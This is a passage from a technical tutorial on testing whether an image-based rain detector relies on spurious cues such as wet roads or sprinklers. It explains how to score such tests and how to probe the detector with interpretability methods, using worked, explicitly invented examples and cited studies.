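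The classifier had the same problem on unedited photographs. It was right on 86.6% of those that showed a racket with a person, but on only 41.2% of those that showed a racket alone. When there was no racket, a person lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. Even so, photographs of people without rackets accounted for about 40% of the classifier's errors, because COCO has so many such photographs. A rain detector may likewise make many of its errors on any kind of dry-weather scene that is very common where it is used, even if it rarely gets such scenes wrong.

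Plumb and colleagues applied the test to about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which removing the second object changed the answer at least 40% of the time. Some of the links were negative. For example, a cat made the classifier less likely to detect a tie. A rain detector could learn that a visible sprinkler head means no rain. Removing the head from a sprinkler scene but leaving its water would show whether the detector's correct answer depends on the head.

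They also found that a classifier doesn't always use a strong correlation in its training data. In controlled experiments with 13 pairs of objects, accuracy fell little or not at all for five pairs, even when the two objects almost always appeared together. In the full collection, the classifier relied on the presence of people to detect toothbrushes, although the two were almost uncorrelated. A table of training images can therefore help in choosing which cues to test, but finding out which ones the model uses requires a test.

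Wetness is harder to remove from an image than a person is, because it has no outline and a grey box over the road would hide the road as well. The edit has to lighten the asphalt and remove reflections and puddles without changing the rain falling in front of the road. If it also erases some of the rain streaks, a change in the classifier's answer is no longer evidence that the classifier relies on wetness.

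The edit itself can also become a cue. Plumb and colleagues warn that if grey boxes appear only in training photographs that contain a racket, the classifier can learn that a grey box means a racket. When they retrained their classifiers to remove the shortcut, they tried to use equal numbers of edited images with each label. In one example with 200 photographs, 90 show both objects, 90 show neither, and 10 show each object alone. Their method, SPIRE, adds 80 edited photographs to each of the two small groups, half made by removing an object and half by adding one. All four groups then have 90, and the classifier can't infer the label from either kind of edit. They generally used only unedited photographs for final scoring.

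Newer generative image editors can follow a written instruction such as "make the road dry but keep the rain". They produce more convincing pictures than grey boxes do, but they may also make unrequested changes, such as brightening the sky, sharpening distant buildings or removing the rain streaks. Subtracting the edited picture from the original shows where the pixels changed. The engineer can then copy the original pixels back everywhere except on the road, as long as this doesn't leave a visible seam.

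A placebo edit helps separate the effect of dryness from the effect of editing. The same editor repaints the same area of road but is instructed to keep it wet. Suppose the detector's output changes in 50% of rain scenes when the editor makes the road dry and in 8% when it repaints the road wet. Most of the changes then come from the loss of wetness. If the figures were 50% and 45%, most of the changes would come from the editing itself, and the engineer would have to go back to the staged scenes.

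## Scoring the test and deciding how many scenes are enough

With the test scenes collected, the engineer runs the detector on each one and compares its answer with the correct one. Suppose a detector gives these invented results on 2,000 scenes:

| Condition | Scenes | Reports of rain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Sprinkler, no rain | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| Other scenes without rain | 1,500 | 15 | 99% |

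The detector is right on 1,905 scenes, or 95.3%. It is wrong about most of the sprinkler scenes, but they make up only 5% of the set, so they hardly affect the average.

### Scores for each condition

The false alarm rate for a condition *c* in which no rain is falling is

FAR_c = (scenes of type *c* in which the detector reports rain) / (all scenes of type *c*).

The false-positive rate is 60% in scenes with a sprinkler and 1% in the other scenes without rain. Pooling the two groups gives 75/1,600, or 4.7%, which is not an accurate rate for either group.

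Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any condition, here 40%. It depends on how the engineer groups the scenes. With only two groups, rain and no rain, the same classifier would score 95% and 95.3%, so its worst-group accuracy would be 95%. It is often worth grouping scenes by lighting too. *ClearVision* (2025), which classifies weather in traffic-camera images, raised accuracy from 67.0% to 85.9% by enhancing the night-time images.

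The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Øydvin and colleagues used for microwave links, combines all four kinds of outcome:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of rain scenes the detector reports and FN the number it misses. FP counts false alarms, and TN counts the scenes without rain that it gets right. For the table above,

MCC = (380 × 1,525 − 75 × 20) / √(455 × 400 × 1,600 × 1,545) ≈ 0.86.

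The coefficient's main advantage is that a detector can't score well by always choosing the more common answer. A detector that always answered "no rain" would be 80% accurate on these scenes, and one real model was 91% accurate on its test without ever reporting rain. The coefficient's formula gives 0/0 for such a detector, which by convention counts as 0.

The coefficient still depends on the mix of scenes. If 800 of the 1,600 scenes without rain showed sprinklers, the same detector would score 0.52 instead of 0.86. We can therefore use the coefficient to compare detectors on the same test set, but not across different test sets. The false alarm rate for each condition doesn't depend on the mix, so it should come first in any report.

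### How many independent scenes

Suppose a different detector gives no false alarms in 30 sprinkler scenes. Its true false alarm rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is *p* and the scenes are independent, the chance of no false alarms in *n* scenes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 30 scenes the limit is 9.5%, and for 300 scenes it is 1.0%. A small test also misses real faults. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 5% would make no errors on 30 sprinkler scenes 21% of the time.

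A few false alarms raise the limit only moderately. One false alarm in 300 scenes gives an upper limit of about 1.6%, and three give about 2.6%.

The number of scenes needed depends on the false alarm rate the detector's users can accept. Suppose sprinklers run 5% of the time at a site, and the owner will accept false alarms from them in at most 0.1% of all frames. The false alarm rate under sprinklers must then be below 2%, and showing this takes about 150 independent sprinkler scenes without a false alarm.

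Small groups also make worst-group accuracy misleading. If a test has 12 conditions with 20 scenes each, and the detector's true accuracy is 90% in every condition, at least one condition will score 80% or lower by chance in about 82% of tests. Before concluding that the detector is weaker in the worst-scoring condition, the engineer should collect new scenes for that condition and score them separately.

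### Frames from the same site

Frames from one video are not independent. If a detector mistakes a sprinkler for rain in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next. The within-site correlation *ρ* measures this. It is 0 if errors at a site are no more alike than errors at different sites, and 1 if the detector is always right at some sites and always wrong at others. With *n* frames in total and *m* from each site, the effective number of independent frames is

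*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

If 1,000 frames come from 10 sites, with 100 from each and a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same site, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The sample is then equivalent to about 20 independent frames. If none of the frames gave a false alarm, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be about 14%, whereas treating all 1,000 as independent would give 0.3%.

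Filming for longer at the same sites hardly helps. Ten thousand frames from these 10 sites would still be worth about 20 independent frames, but 1,000 frames from 100 sites would be worth about 182. By the same formula, Ba and colleagues' pairs of webcam frames from 101 videos would be worth only about 200 independent pairs.

The value of 0.5 is only an example. The engineer has to estimate the correlation from the detector's errors, which is impossible if it made none. In that case, the cautious choice is to count each site once, so no false alarms at 10 sites gives an upper limit of 26% on the false alarm rate.

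### Scoring matched pairs

Matched pairs need a different calculation, because what matters is how often the answer changes within a pair. Suppose an engineer films 200 pairs of scenes without rain, with the sprinkler off in one scene and on in the other, and gets these results:

| | "Rain" with sprinkler on | "No rain" with sprinkler on |
|---|---|---|
| "Rain" with sprinkler off | 12 | 4 |
| "No rain" with sprinkler off | 46 | 138 |

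Turning the sprinkler on changed the answer to "rain" in 46 pairs and away from it in 4. The other 150 pairs did not change, so they carry no information about the direction of the effect. McNemar's test uses only the two kinds of change:

(46 − 4)² / (46 + 4) = 35.3.

If the sprinkler had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 35.3 or higher would occur about three times in a billion.

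The statistic measures how strong the evidence is, not how large the effect is. The false alarm rate rises from 16/200 (8%) to 58/200 (29%), an increase of 21 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 27. With ten times as many pairs in the same proportions, the statistic would be 353, but the increase would still be 21 points.

The test also assumes the pairs are independent. If all 200 came from 10 gardens, it would be safer to work out the net change in each garden. A shift towards "rain" in nine of the ten would still be good evidence, since a result at least that lopsided in either direction would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

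### What an alarm means at a particular site

The detector from the start of this section reports rain in 95% of rain scenes, 60% of sprinkler scenes and 1% of other scenes without rain. How far its owner should trust an alarm depends on how common each condition is where the detector works. If it rains for a share *r* of the time and sprinklers run in dry weather for a share *s*, the share of alarms that are really rain, known as precision, is

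0.95*r* / [0.95*r* + 0.60*s* + 0.01(1 − *r* − *s*)].

The table compares 10,000 frames from a showery town with 10,000 from a dry suburb full of lawns.

| | Showery town (rain 10%, sprinklers 0.5%) | Dry suburb (rain 1%, sprinklers 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms during rain | 950 | 95 |
| Alarms under sprinklers | 30 | 300 |
| Other false alarms | 90 | 94 |
| Share of alarms that are rain | 89% | 19% |

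In the suburb, about four alarms in five are false, although the detector hasn't changed. Its overall accuracy barely shows the problem, falling from 98.3% to 96.0%.

Even if the detector never gave a false alarm for a sprinkler, only 95 of its 189 alarms there would be correct. Rain is so rare that a 1% false alarm rate in other scenes produces nearly as many alarms as the rain does. This calculation needs a local estimate of how often sprinklers run.

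### Moving the threshold

A classifier reports rain when its score exceeds a threshold. Raising that threshold reduces false alarms but causes the classifier to miss more rain. The table gives invented figures for the same detector at three thresholds. The last two columns show the number of frames out of 10,000 in the dry suburb.

| Threshold | Rain missed | False alarm rate, sprinklers | False alarm rate, other scenes | Missed rain frames | False alarms |
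|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 75% | 4% | 2 | 751 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 60% | 1% | 5 | 394 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 40% | 0.2% | 20 | 219 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 avoids 175 false alarms but misses 15 more frames of rain. That is worthwhile if missing a frame of rain is less than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. A weather service might accept this trade, but it is probably wrong for a wiper control, where a missed frame could leave a driver looking through wet glass.

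At a threshold of 0.8, the detector still reports rain in 40% of sprinkler scenes, because many of them score as high as real rain. No threshold can separate two scenes with the same score. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of rain detected against the false alarm rate at every threshold, would show this overlap. Separate curves for rain against sprinklers and rain against ordinary dry scenes are best, because a single curve would mostly reflect the easy scenes.

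The engineer should choose the threshold using scenes from different sites than those used for the final score. Otherwise the threshold will fit chance features of the test set, and the score will be too high.

### Asking a general model whether it is raining

A vision-language model gives text answers to questions about an image or video, so someone with a camera can ask one "is it raining?" without training a classifier. Recent weather tests of these models include no sprinklers, but they show how the models can fail and how a test can hide those failures.

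Rivera, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2025) used 257 driving scenes from Germany in *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models*. The best model at choosing among seven weather labels was 76.7% accurate, but its macro F1 score was only 37.5%. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In one rainy scene with snow on the ground, most models answered "snowy" despite the drops on the lens. The state of the ground apparently outweighed the evidence of rain, and wet asphalt could have the same effect.

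The models scored higher on road condition than on weather. The best one told dry, wet, snowy, icy and muddy roads apart with 99.2% accuracy and a macro F1 of 86.6%. The two sets of labels differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that these models recognise wetness more easily than weather.

A prompt can also include instructions to use a proxy. In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (Yang, Xu and Yang, 2025), GPT-4o wrote step-by-step instructions for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to classify highway clips as clear, rainy or snowy. The instructions list mist, tyre spray, moving wipers and wet pavement as signs of rain. A model that followed them could classify a clip of a drying road as rainy.

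The smaller model correctly classified 71.2% of the rainy clips with these instructions and 73.2% with a simple question, but the difference may not be real. There were 73 rainy clips, and 52 correct answers is 71.2% of 73 or 73.2% of 71. The model may therefore have classified 52 clips correctly both times, with two clips missing from the total for the simple question.

For clear clips, the figures were 95.5% and 92.4%, so false reports of rain were uncommon. But Yang and colleagues defined no category for a wet road without rain or snow. Their road-wetness data has 73 "rainy fully wet" clips and 66 "sunny dry" clips, exactly the numbers of rainy and clear clips in the weather test. If these are the same clips, the test covers only two cells of the four-cell design, and a model that used only the road's appearance could score 100% on them.

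Some tests don't measure false alarms. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, collected ten images for each of 232 road and weather conditions, including 12 weather conditions. They labelled each image only with its main condition and measured recall, the share of images for which the model named that condition. A model could therefore add "rain" to its answer for every wet street without lowering its recall. On the weather images, recall was 0.77 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between the first two is about six of the 120 images and could easily be chance.

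The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice among those three models. Across all 232 conditions, GPT-4o's recall was 0.40 when Ünal and colleagues gave it a plain list of labels, and 0.73 when they split the task among five imagined experts with reasoning instructions. Asking the model to check its first answer lowered recall to 0.36. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model and prompt tested, and changing the prompt means repeating the test.

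Another problem with yes-or-no questions is that some models favour one answer. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small open models questions such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The table shows three of the models' accuracy on the bad-weather questions.

| Model | All questions | Correct answer "yes" | Correct answer "no" |
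|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 67.8% | 65.8% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 43.8% | 85.8% |
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 76.0% | 46.5% |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same average, but SmolVLM misses more than half of the cases where the answer is "yes". A rain detector with this bias would raise few false alarms under sprinklers but would also miss a lot of rain. Asking the opposite question can expose the bias. When Gangisetty and colleagues negated their questions, five of the six models scored between 37% and 52%, while the sixth, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, scored 73%.

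They also paired clear scenes with copies that had synthetic rain added. The rain changed the answer in 16% of pairs for Moondream and 43% for PaliGemma, the lowest and highest rates of the six models. This measure counts changes in both directions. In the sprinkler example above, it would be 25% (50 of 200 pairs), the same as if the answer had changed to "rain" in 25 pairs and away from it in 25. McNemar's test distinguishes the two cases. The pairs also came from only 24 clear scenes, each used with many questions, so the effective sample is small.

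Newer models do better at related tasks. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) asks questions about video filmed in bad weather. On rainy video, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86.3% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 84.2%, compared with 67.4% for the small open model Qwen3-VL 8B. These questions test whether a model can follow events despite the rain, so a model that answers them well might still mistake a sprinkler for rain.

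### Repeated tries and close variants

A conventional classifier usually gives the same score each time it is run on the same frame. A vision-language model may output "no" for a sprinkler scene on one run and "yes" on the next, so one run per scene is not enough to show how reliable it is.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability with 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every try of every variant in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

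These figures probably overstate how often such models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model from a panel of five had got it wrong in four tries. The figures are still a good reason for a rain tester to repeat each question. A family for a sprinkler scene could consist of the original picture, a tighter crop, a view from a few metres to the left, and the original with the question reworded. Asking about each variant four times gives 16 answers.

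Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get all 16 answers right for about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). If it instead always fails on the same 3% of families, it will get all 16 right for the other 97%. Taking a majority vote over several answers can reduce random errors, but it will not help with a sprinkler that the model mistakes for rain every time.

Repeated answers on the same scene do not count as extra scenes. Thirty sprinkler scenes with 16 answers each count as 30 scenes when we calculate the upper limit on the false alarm rate.

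### Whether the test measures reliance on wetness

A detector can pass a sprinkler test without distinguishing sprinklers from rain, for example by recognising the garden. A vision-language model may pass using the question alone. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models given no image still described one, and that these descriptions looked no different from those of real images. A convincing explanation such as "I can see drops falling" is therefore weak evidence that the model used the drops. Merely naming the dataset also raised accuracy, which suggests the models had learned patterns from public test sets.

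Running the whole test with blank images gives a baseline. If the model scores 80% on blank images, perhaps because it always answers "no" and 80% of the scenes have no rain, then 85% with the real images is a poor result. Keeping newly filmed sprinkler scenes off the internet prevents later models from training on them.

Even well-known tests for shortcuts can rank the same methods differently. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies for methods meant to stop models from relying on spurious correlations. The best method on Waterbirds, which has images of birds on land and water backgrounds, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

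They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

1. Ordinary training should produce a model that does much worse on some groups than on others.
2. Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
3. The benchmark should agree most closely with others in which the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty.

To measure that difficulty, Bell and colleagues train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on small groups, then compare them on the worst group in the test data:

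*K* = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model)].

A high *K* means that discouraging the shortcut makes the model much better at the hard cases. *K* was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the spurious correlation was probably not the main difficulty in NICO++. ImageNetBG, a benchmark with altered backgrounds, met none of the three requirements. An ordinary model did about equally well on all of ImageNetBG's groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 percentage points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds.

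A classifier that detects only wetness should fail the sprinkler test, and this is easy to check. The engineer trains a classifier on footage in which the ground is wet only when it rains, so that it is likely to learn wetness, and runs it on the test. If the classifier passes, the test is too easy or contains some other clue. The test should also distinguish between detectors, and checking this takes several of them. If they all score between 94% and 96% on the sprinkler scenes, the test can't be used to choose among them.

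*K* can show whether wetness makes the scenes hard if the training set includes some wet scenes without rain that can be given extra weight. If the extra weight hardly improves the score on sprinkler scenes filmed at night, the difficulty may be darkness.

The third requirement calls for more than one sprinkler test. The engineer can rank the same detectors on staged sprinklers, on park irrigation and on photographs with added water. If a detector comes first on the staged scenes and last on the irrigation footage, one of the tests may be measuring something else, such as whether the detector recognises a hose or the light at dawn.

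## Finding which cue the model uses by looking inside it

Test scenes reveal only the confounds that someone thought to film. An engineer who looks inside the classifier may find others, such as headlight glare on a dry road at night, and may also learn why it labeled a staged sprinkler scene as rain.

Some weather classifiers are likely to respond to wetness because of how their designers think about weather. Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026), in *Style-Based Neural Architectures for Real-Time Weather Classification*, built networks that sort images into sun, rain, snow and fog. They assumed that weather mainly changes how objects look, and that objects in a storm look duller and more reflective because they are wet. Their best network had an F1 score of 98.8% on its own test set and 79% to 94% on four other datasets. A network could get those scores by detecting either falling rain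 or wet surfaces.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of a picture by how strongly it affects the classifier's score. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

*M*_ij = |∂*f*/∂*x*_ij|,

where *f* is the rain score and *x*_ij is the brightness of the pixel in row *i* and column *j*. A large value means that a slight change to that pixel would change the score a lot. If the map is brightest on the road, the engineer has reason to suspect wetness. But the map gives only a location, and the same pixels also contain streaks of rain falling in front of the asphalt.

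Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations like these expose a shortcut. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many it then assigned to the cue's class. They treated a network as faulty if more than 85% switched and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

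When an image contained the tag, heat maps from the faulty networks highlighted it, but so did many maps from normal networks, which did not use the tag to classify images. The normal networks' maps scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to the map expected from a faulty network, on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate. A bright puddle on a heat map is therefore weak evidence that a rain detector relies on puddles. None of the heat-map methods reliably exposed the blurred background. Rain has similar cues, such as haze and dull light, which affect the whole picture and may leave no bright spot on a map.

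Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how sensitive a classifier's answer is to a concept the user defines with example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer. They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a faulty classifier, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. With each kind of explanation, it was 3 among participants who had not been warned about possible spurious cues. Among participants who had been warned, only those using concept activation rejected the classifier, with a median of 2.

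These methods are therefore better for checking a suspected cue than for finding an unknown one. An engineer who suspects that sprinklers trigger the classifier should make heat maps for the output "rain" from scenes with a running sprinkler. Maps of ordinary dry streets are unlikely to help. However, the subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations.

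### Masking parts of the image

Masking measures a region's effect directly. The engineer covers part of the picture, runs the detector again and records how far the score falls. These are invented results for one frame from the middle of a shower:

| Covered region | Rain score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | – |
| Road | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Air above the road | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Road and air | 0.22 | 0.72 |

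Covering only the road or only the air hardly changes the score, but covering both makes it drop sharply, so either one is enough for the detector to report rain. Masking regions only one at a time could suggest that neither matters, so the engineer also has to mask them together.

As with edited photographs, the patch used to cover part of the image can affect the classifier's answer. A smooth grey patch, for example, may resemble dry asphalt. Repeating the test with a blurred patch, and with a patch of dry road from the same camera, would show how much the choice of patch matters.

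### Probes for wetness and falling drops

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, *h*. A probe for wet ground takes this list as its input and calculates

P(wet) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))),

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labelled examples. The test goes like this:

1. Run the detector on equal numbers of scenes from the four-cell design, and save *h* for each scene.
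2. Train one probe to predict whether the ground is wet and another to predict whether drops are falling. The detector itself stays unchanged.
3. Score both probes on scenes from sites that were not in their training data.
4. Repeat the test on an untrained copy of the network. If the probes do equally well there, their success is not evidence that the detector learned anything about the two cues.

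Having equal numbers of scenes in the four cells keeps a probe for falling drops from scoring well just by detecting wetness. A probe that detected only wetness could score 96% on the 10,000 traffic-camera frames from the earlier example, but it would score 50% on the four-cell scenes.

Suppose the wetness probe scores 97% and the drops probe 91%, and both do much worse on the untrained copy. The detector then contains information about both cues, but it may not use that information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat whether information is present and whether it is used as separate questions, and give an example from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

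### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that a network can encode a feature but make little use of it in its predictions. They used Waterbirds, a dataset where each image is a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto another. In the standard training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the test set, half of each kind appear over each background (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023). Kirichenko and colleagues varied the 95% figure and tested the networks on both ordinary images and the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

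| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds did very badly on birds with mismatched ones. Yet when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on birds without backgrounds. It had learned what the birds look like but gave the background too much weight.

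Those weights are in the last layer, which multiplies each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and replaced the last one with one trained on a small set in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Mean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because they weighted the mean to match the training mix of images, in which the background usually predicts the bird.

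A simple rain detector shows how the same repair could work. Suppose its earlier layers produce two features, *wet* and *drops*, each equal to 0 or 1, and it reports rain when

3 × *wet* + 1 × *drops* − 2

is above zero. A wet road with nothing falling scores 1, a false alarm. Rain on dry ground scores −1, so the detector misses it. Training a new last layer on four-cell scenes might change the formula to

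0.5 × *wet* + 3 × *drops* − 2.

The wet road now scores −1.5 and rain on dry ground scores 1, so the classifier gets both right. But a sprinkler on a wet lawn scores 1.5, the same as rain on a wet road. No choice of weights can separate these two unless the earlier layers also supply a feature that differs between them, such as whether distant buildings look hazy.

Retraining the last layer is a useful diagnostic test even if nobody plans to use the new version. If it greatly improves the results on sprinkler scenes from new sites, the earlier layers already encoded the information needed. If it doesn't, those layers may lack that information or encode it in a form that a weighted sum cannot use.

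The earlier layers do not always learn the harder cue. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' test of digits joined to other pictures. When the digit always matched the class, the networks again relied on it and got 0% of their worst group right. A probe could still accurately identify the other half of the image when it showed a second digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. Similarly, a rain network might not learn about falling drops if the drops are hard to see and every training image shows either both rain and wet ground or neither. The Waterbirds networks had also already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, which gave them a head start.

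### Removing or amplifying an internal direction

Probes can detect information that the network ignores, so the next step is to change the information and see whether the answer changes. The average internal activity in wet scenes differs from the average in otherwise similar dry scenes. That difference, scaled to length 1, is a wetness direction *v*. The amount of wetness in a scene's activity *h* is then *h*·*v*. To remove it, the engineer sets this amount to its dry-scene average *m*:

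*h*′ = *h* + (*m* − *h*·*v*) *v*.

If *h*·*v* is 5 and *m* is 1, this moves the activity 4 units back along *v* and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. The rest of the network then runs as usual on *h*′. To amplify wetness in a dry scene, the engineer instead sets *h*·*v* to its wet-scene average.

The table shows invented results for the detector in the earlier four-cell example, which reported rain in 71% of scenes with wet ground and nothing falling.

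| Change to internal activity | Reports of rain, wet ground | Reports of rain, dry ground |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 2% |
| Wetness set to dry level | 11% | 2% |
| Random direction, change of the same size | 69% | 2% |
| Wetness set to wet level | 72% | 63% |

No water is falling in any of these scenes. Removing wetness prevents most of the false alarms, adding it creates new ones, and a random change of the same size has almost no effect. Together, these results are good evidence that the detector uses something along this direction.

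Wet asphalt is dark, so the wetness direction could also carry information about brightness. The engineer can check this by training new probes to detect brightness from the altered activity. If they no longer can, the test has removed both cues, and the engineer needs a better direction, perhaps one found using scenes matched for brightness.

A small effect is harder to interpret, because the detector may ignore the direction or may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers disable part of a network, later parts can partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. They compare this with zebra finches. Silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region.

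### Searching for cues that nobody named

Probes and directions need a labelled cue such as wetness, so they can miss a confound that nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no such label. It rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

*z* = TopK(W_enc(*h* − *b*)),  *ĥ* = W_dec *z* + *b*.

TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training makes the reconstruction *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. A person then names each feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. In a rain detector, they might find a feature for headlight glare or open umbrellas.

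*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to every layer of several vision transformers, a common type of image network, and named about 6,600 features by hand. The study examined seven ImageNet classes that earlier work had linked to spurious cues. To recognise a freight car, for example, one network combined features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Removing one spurious feature per class made the network better at telling images of the real object from images that contained only the spurious cue. The score for this, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, rose from 0.854 to 0.904. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

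In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) automated the search with a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which also tracks how features in one layer affect later layers. Their method flags a feature as spurious if the network connects it strongly to a class but it is rarely active in images of that class. Without human labels, the method flagged graffiti as a spurious cue for "freight car" and bird feeders as one for "hummingbird", both of which earlier researchers had also found.

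This rule would probably miss wetness in a rain detector. In the traffic-camera example, 95% of the rainy frames show wet ground, so a wetness feature would be strongly connected to "rain" and often active in rainy images. Chen and colleagues' method classifies such features as causal. The method seems better suited to cues that are rare in rainy images but strongly connected to "rain", as umbrellas might be.

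In a separate test on Waterbirds, Chen and colleagues removed the features that were important for images with one background but not the other. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features lowered accuracy to 22%, so removing the wrong features can do harm. The test needed images sorted by background, so someone had to know the spurious cue already.

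Masking the part of an image where a feature is active can give a different result from suppressing the feature itself. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a network that identifies types of aircraft. Blurring the regions where selected features were active weakened the evidence for the network's answer more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the features directly had a much smaller effect and never changed the answer. A region usually activates many features, so blurring a puddle could remove reflections, dark asphalt and the edge of the kerb at once.

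Hu and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained separately on the same network can learn different individual features, although each set as a whole covers much the same information. If one autoencoder learns a "sprinkler" feature, it is worth training a second to see whether the feature appears again.

### SPELUNKA

An engineer can also look for unexpected cues in the images that a model scores highest. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, do this for vision-language models that score how well an image matches a phrase. SPELUNKA examines the model's outputs rather than its internal activity, but like a sparse autoencoder it needs no list of suspected cues. It works as follows:

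1. A second model writes a caption for every image in a collection.
2. A language model extracts the objects and descriptions from each caption, and the program merges those with the same meaning.
3. The model under test ranks all the images by how well they match a phrase such as "person".
4. For each item *e*, the program calculates Δ(*e*) = (share of top-ranked images with *e*) − (share of all images with *e*).
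5. It repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the images and reports items whose 95% interval excludes zero, usually if the difference is at least five percentage points.

On a collection of face photographs, one model ranked smiling faces higher for the word "good". For the word "person", the same model favoured images captioned "Asian woman" by 18.7 points and "Asian man" by 16.9. Parent and colleagues checked 15 of the associations from several models against a second collection of faces, and 14 had the same direction. They also used the items to predict which images a model would rank in its top 5%. With 16 items, the average score was 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing. On Waterbirds, SPELUNKA picked out "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest", but these items were common in the images, so this is weaker evidence that it can find a model's shortcuts.

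For a rain detector, the collection should contain only scenes without rain. Otherwise wet roads would appear near the top because rain wets them. Suppose an engineer ranks 2,000 dry-weather frames by their rain score, and the captions mention a wet road in 60 of the top 100 frames but in only 160 of all 2,000 (8%). The difference is 60% − 8% = 52 percentage points. If headlight glare also appears in 35% of the top frames and 6% of the whole set, the engineer has found a possible confound that nobody staged.

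Captions contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that these need not reverse the result. If the captioner mentions an item in a share *α* of the images that contain it and a share *β* of those that don't, then on average

Δ_observed = (*α* − *β*) Δ_true.

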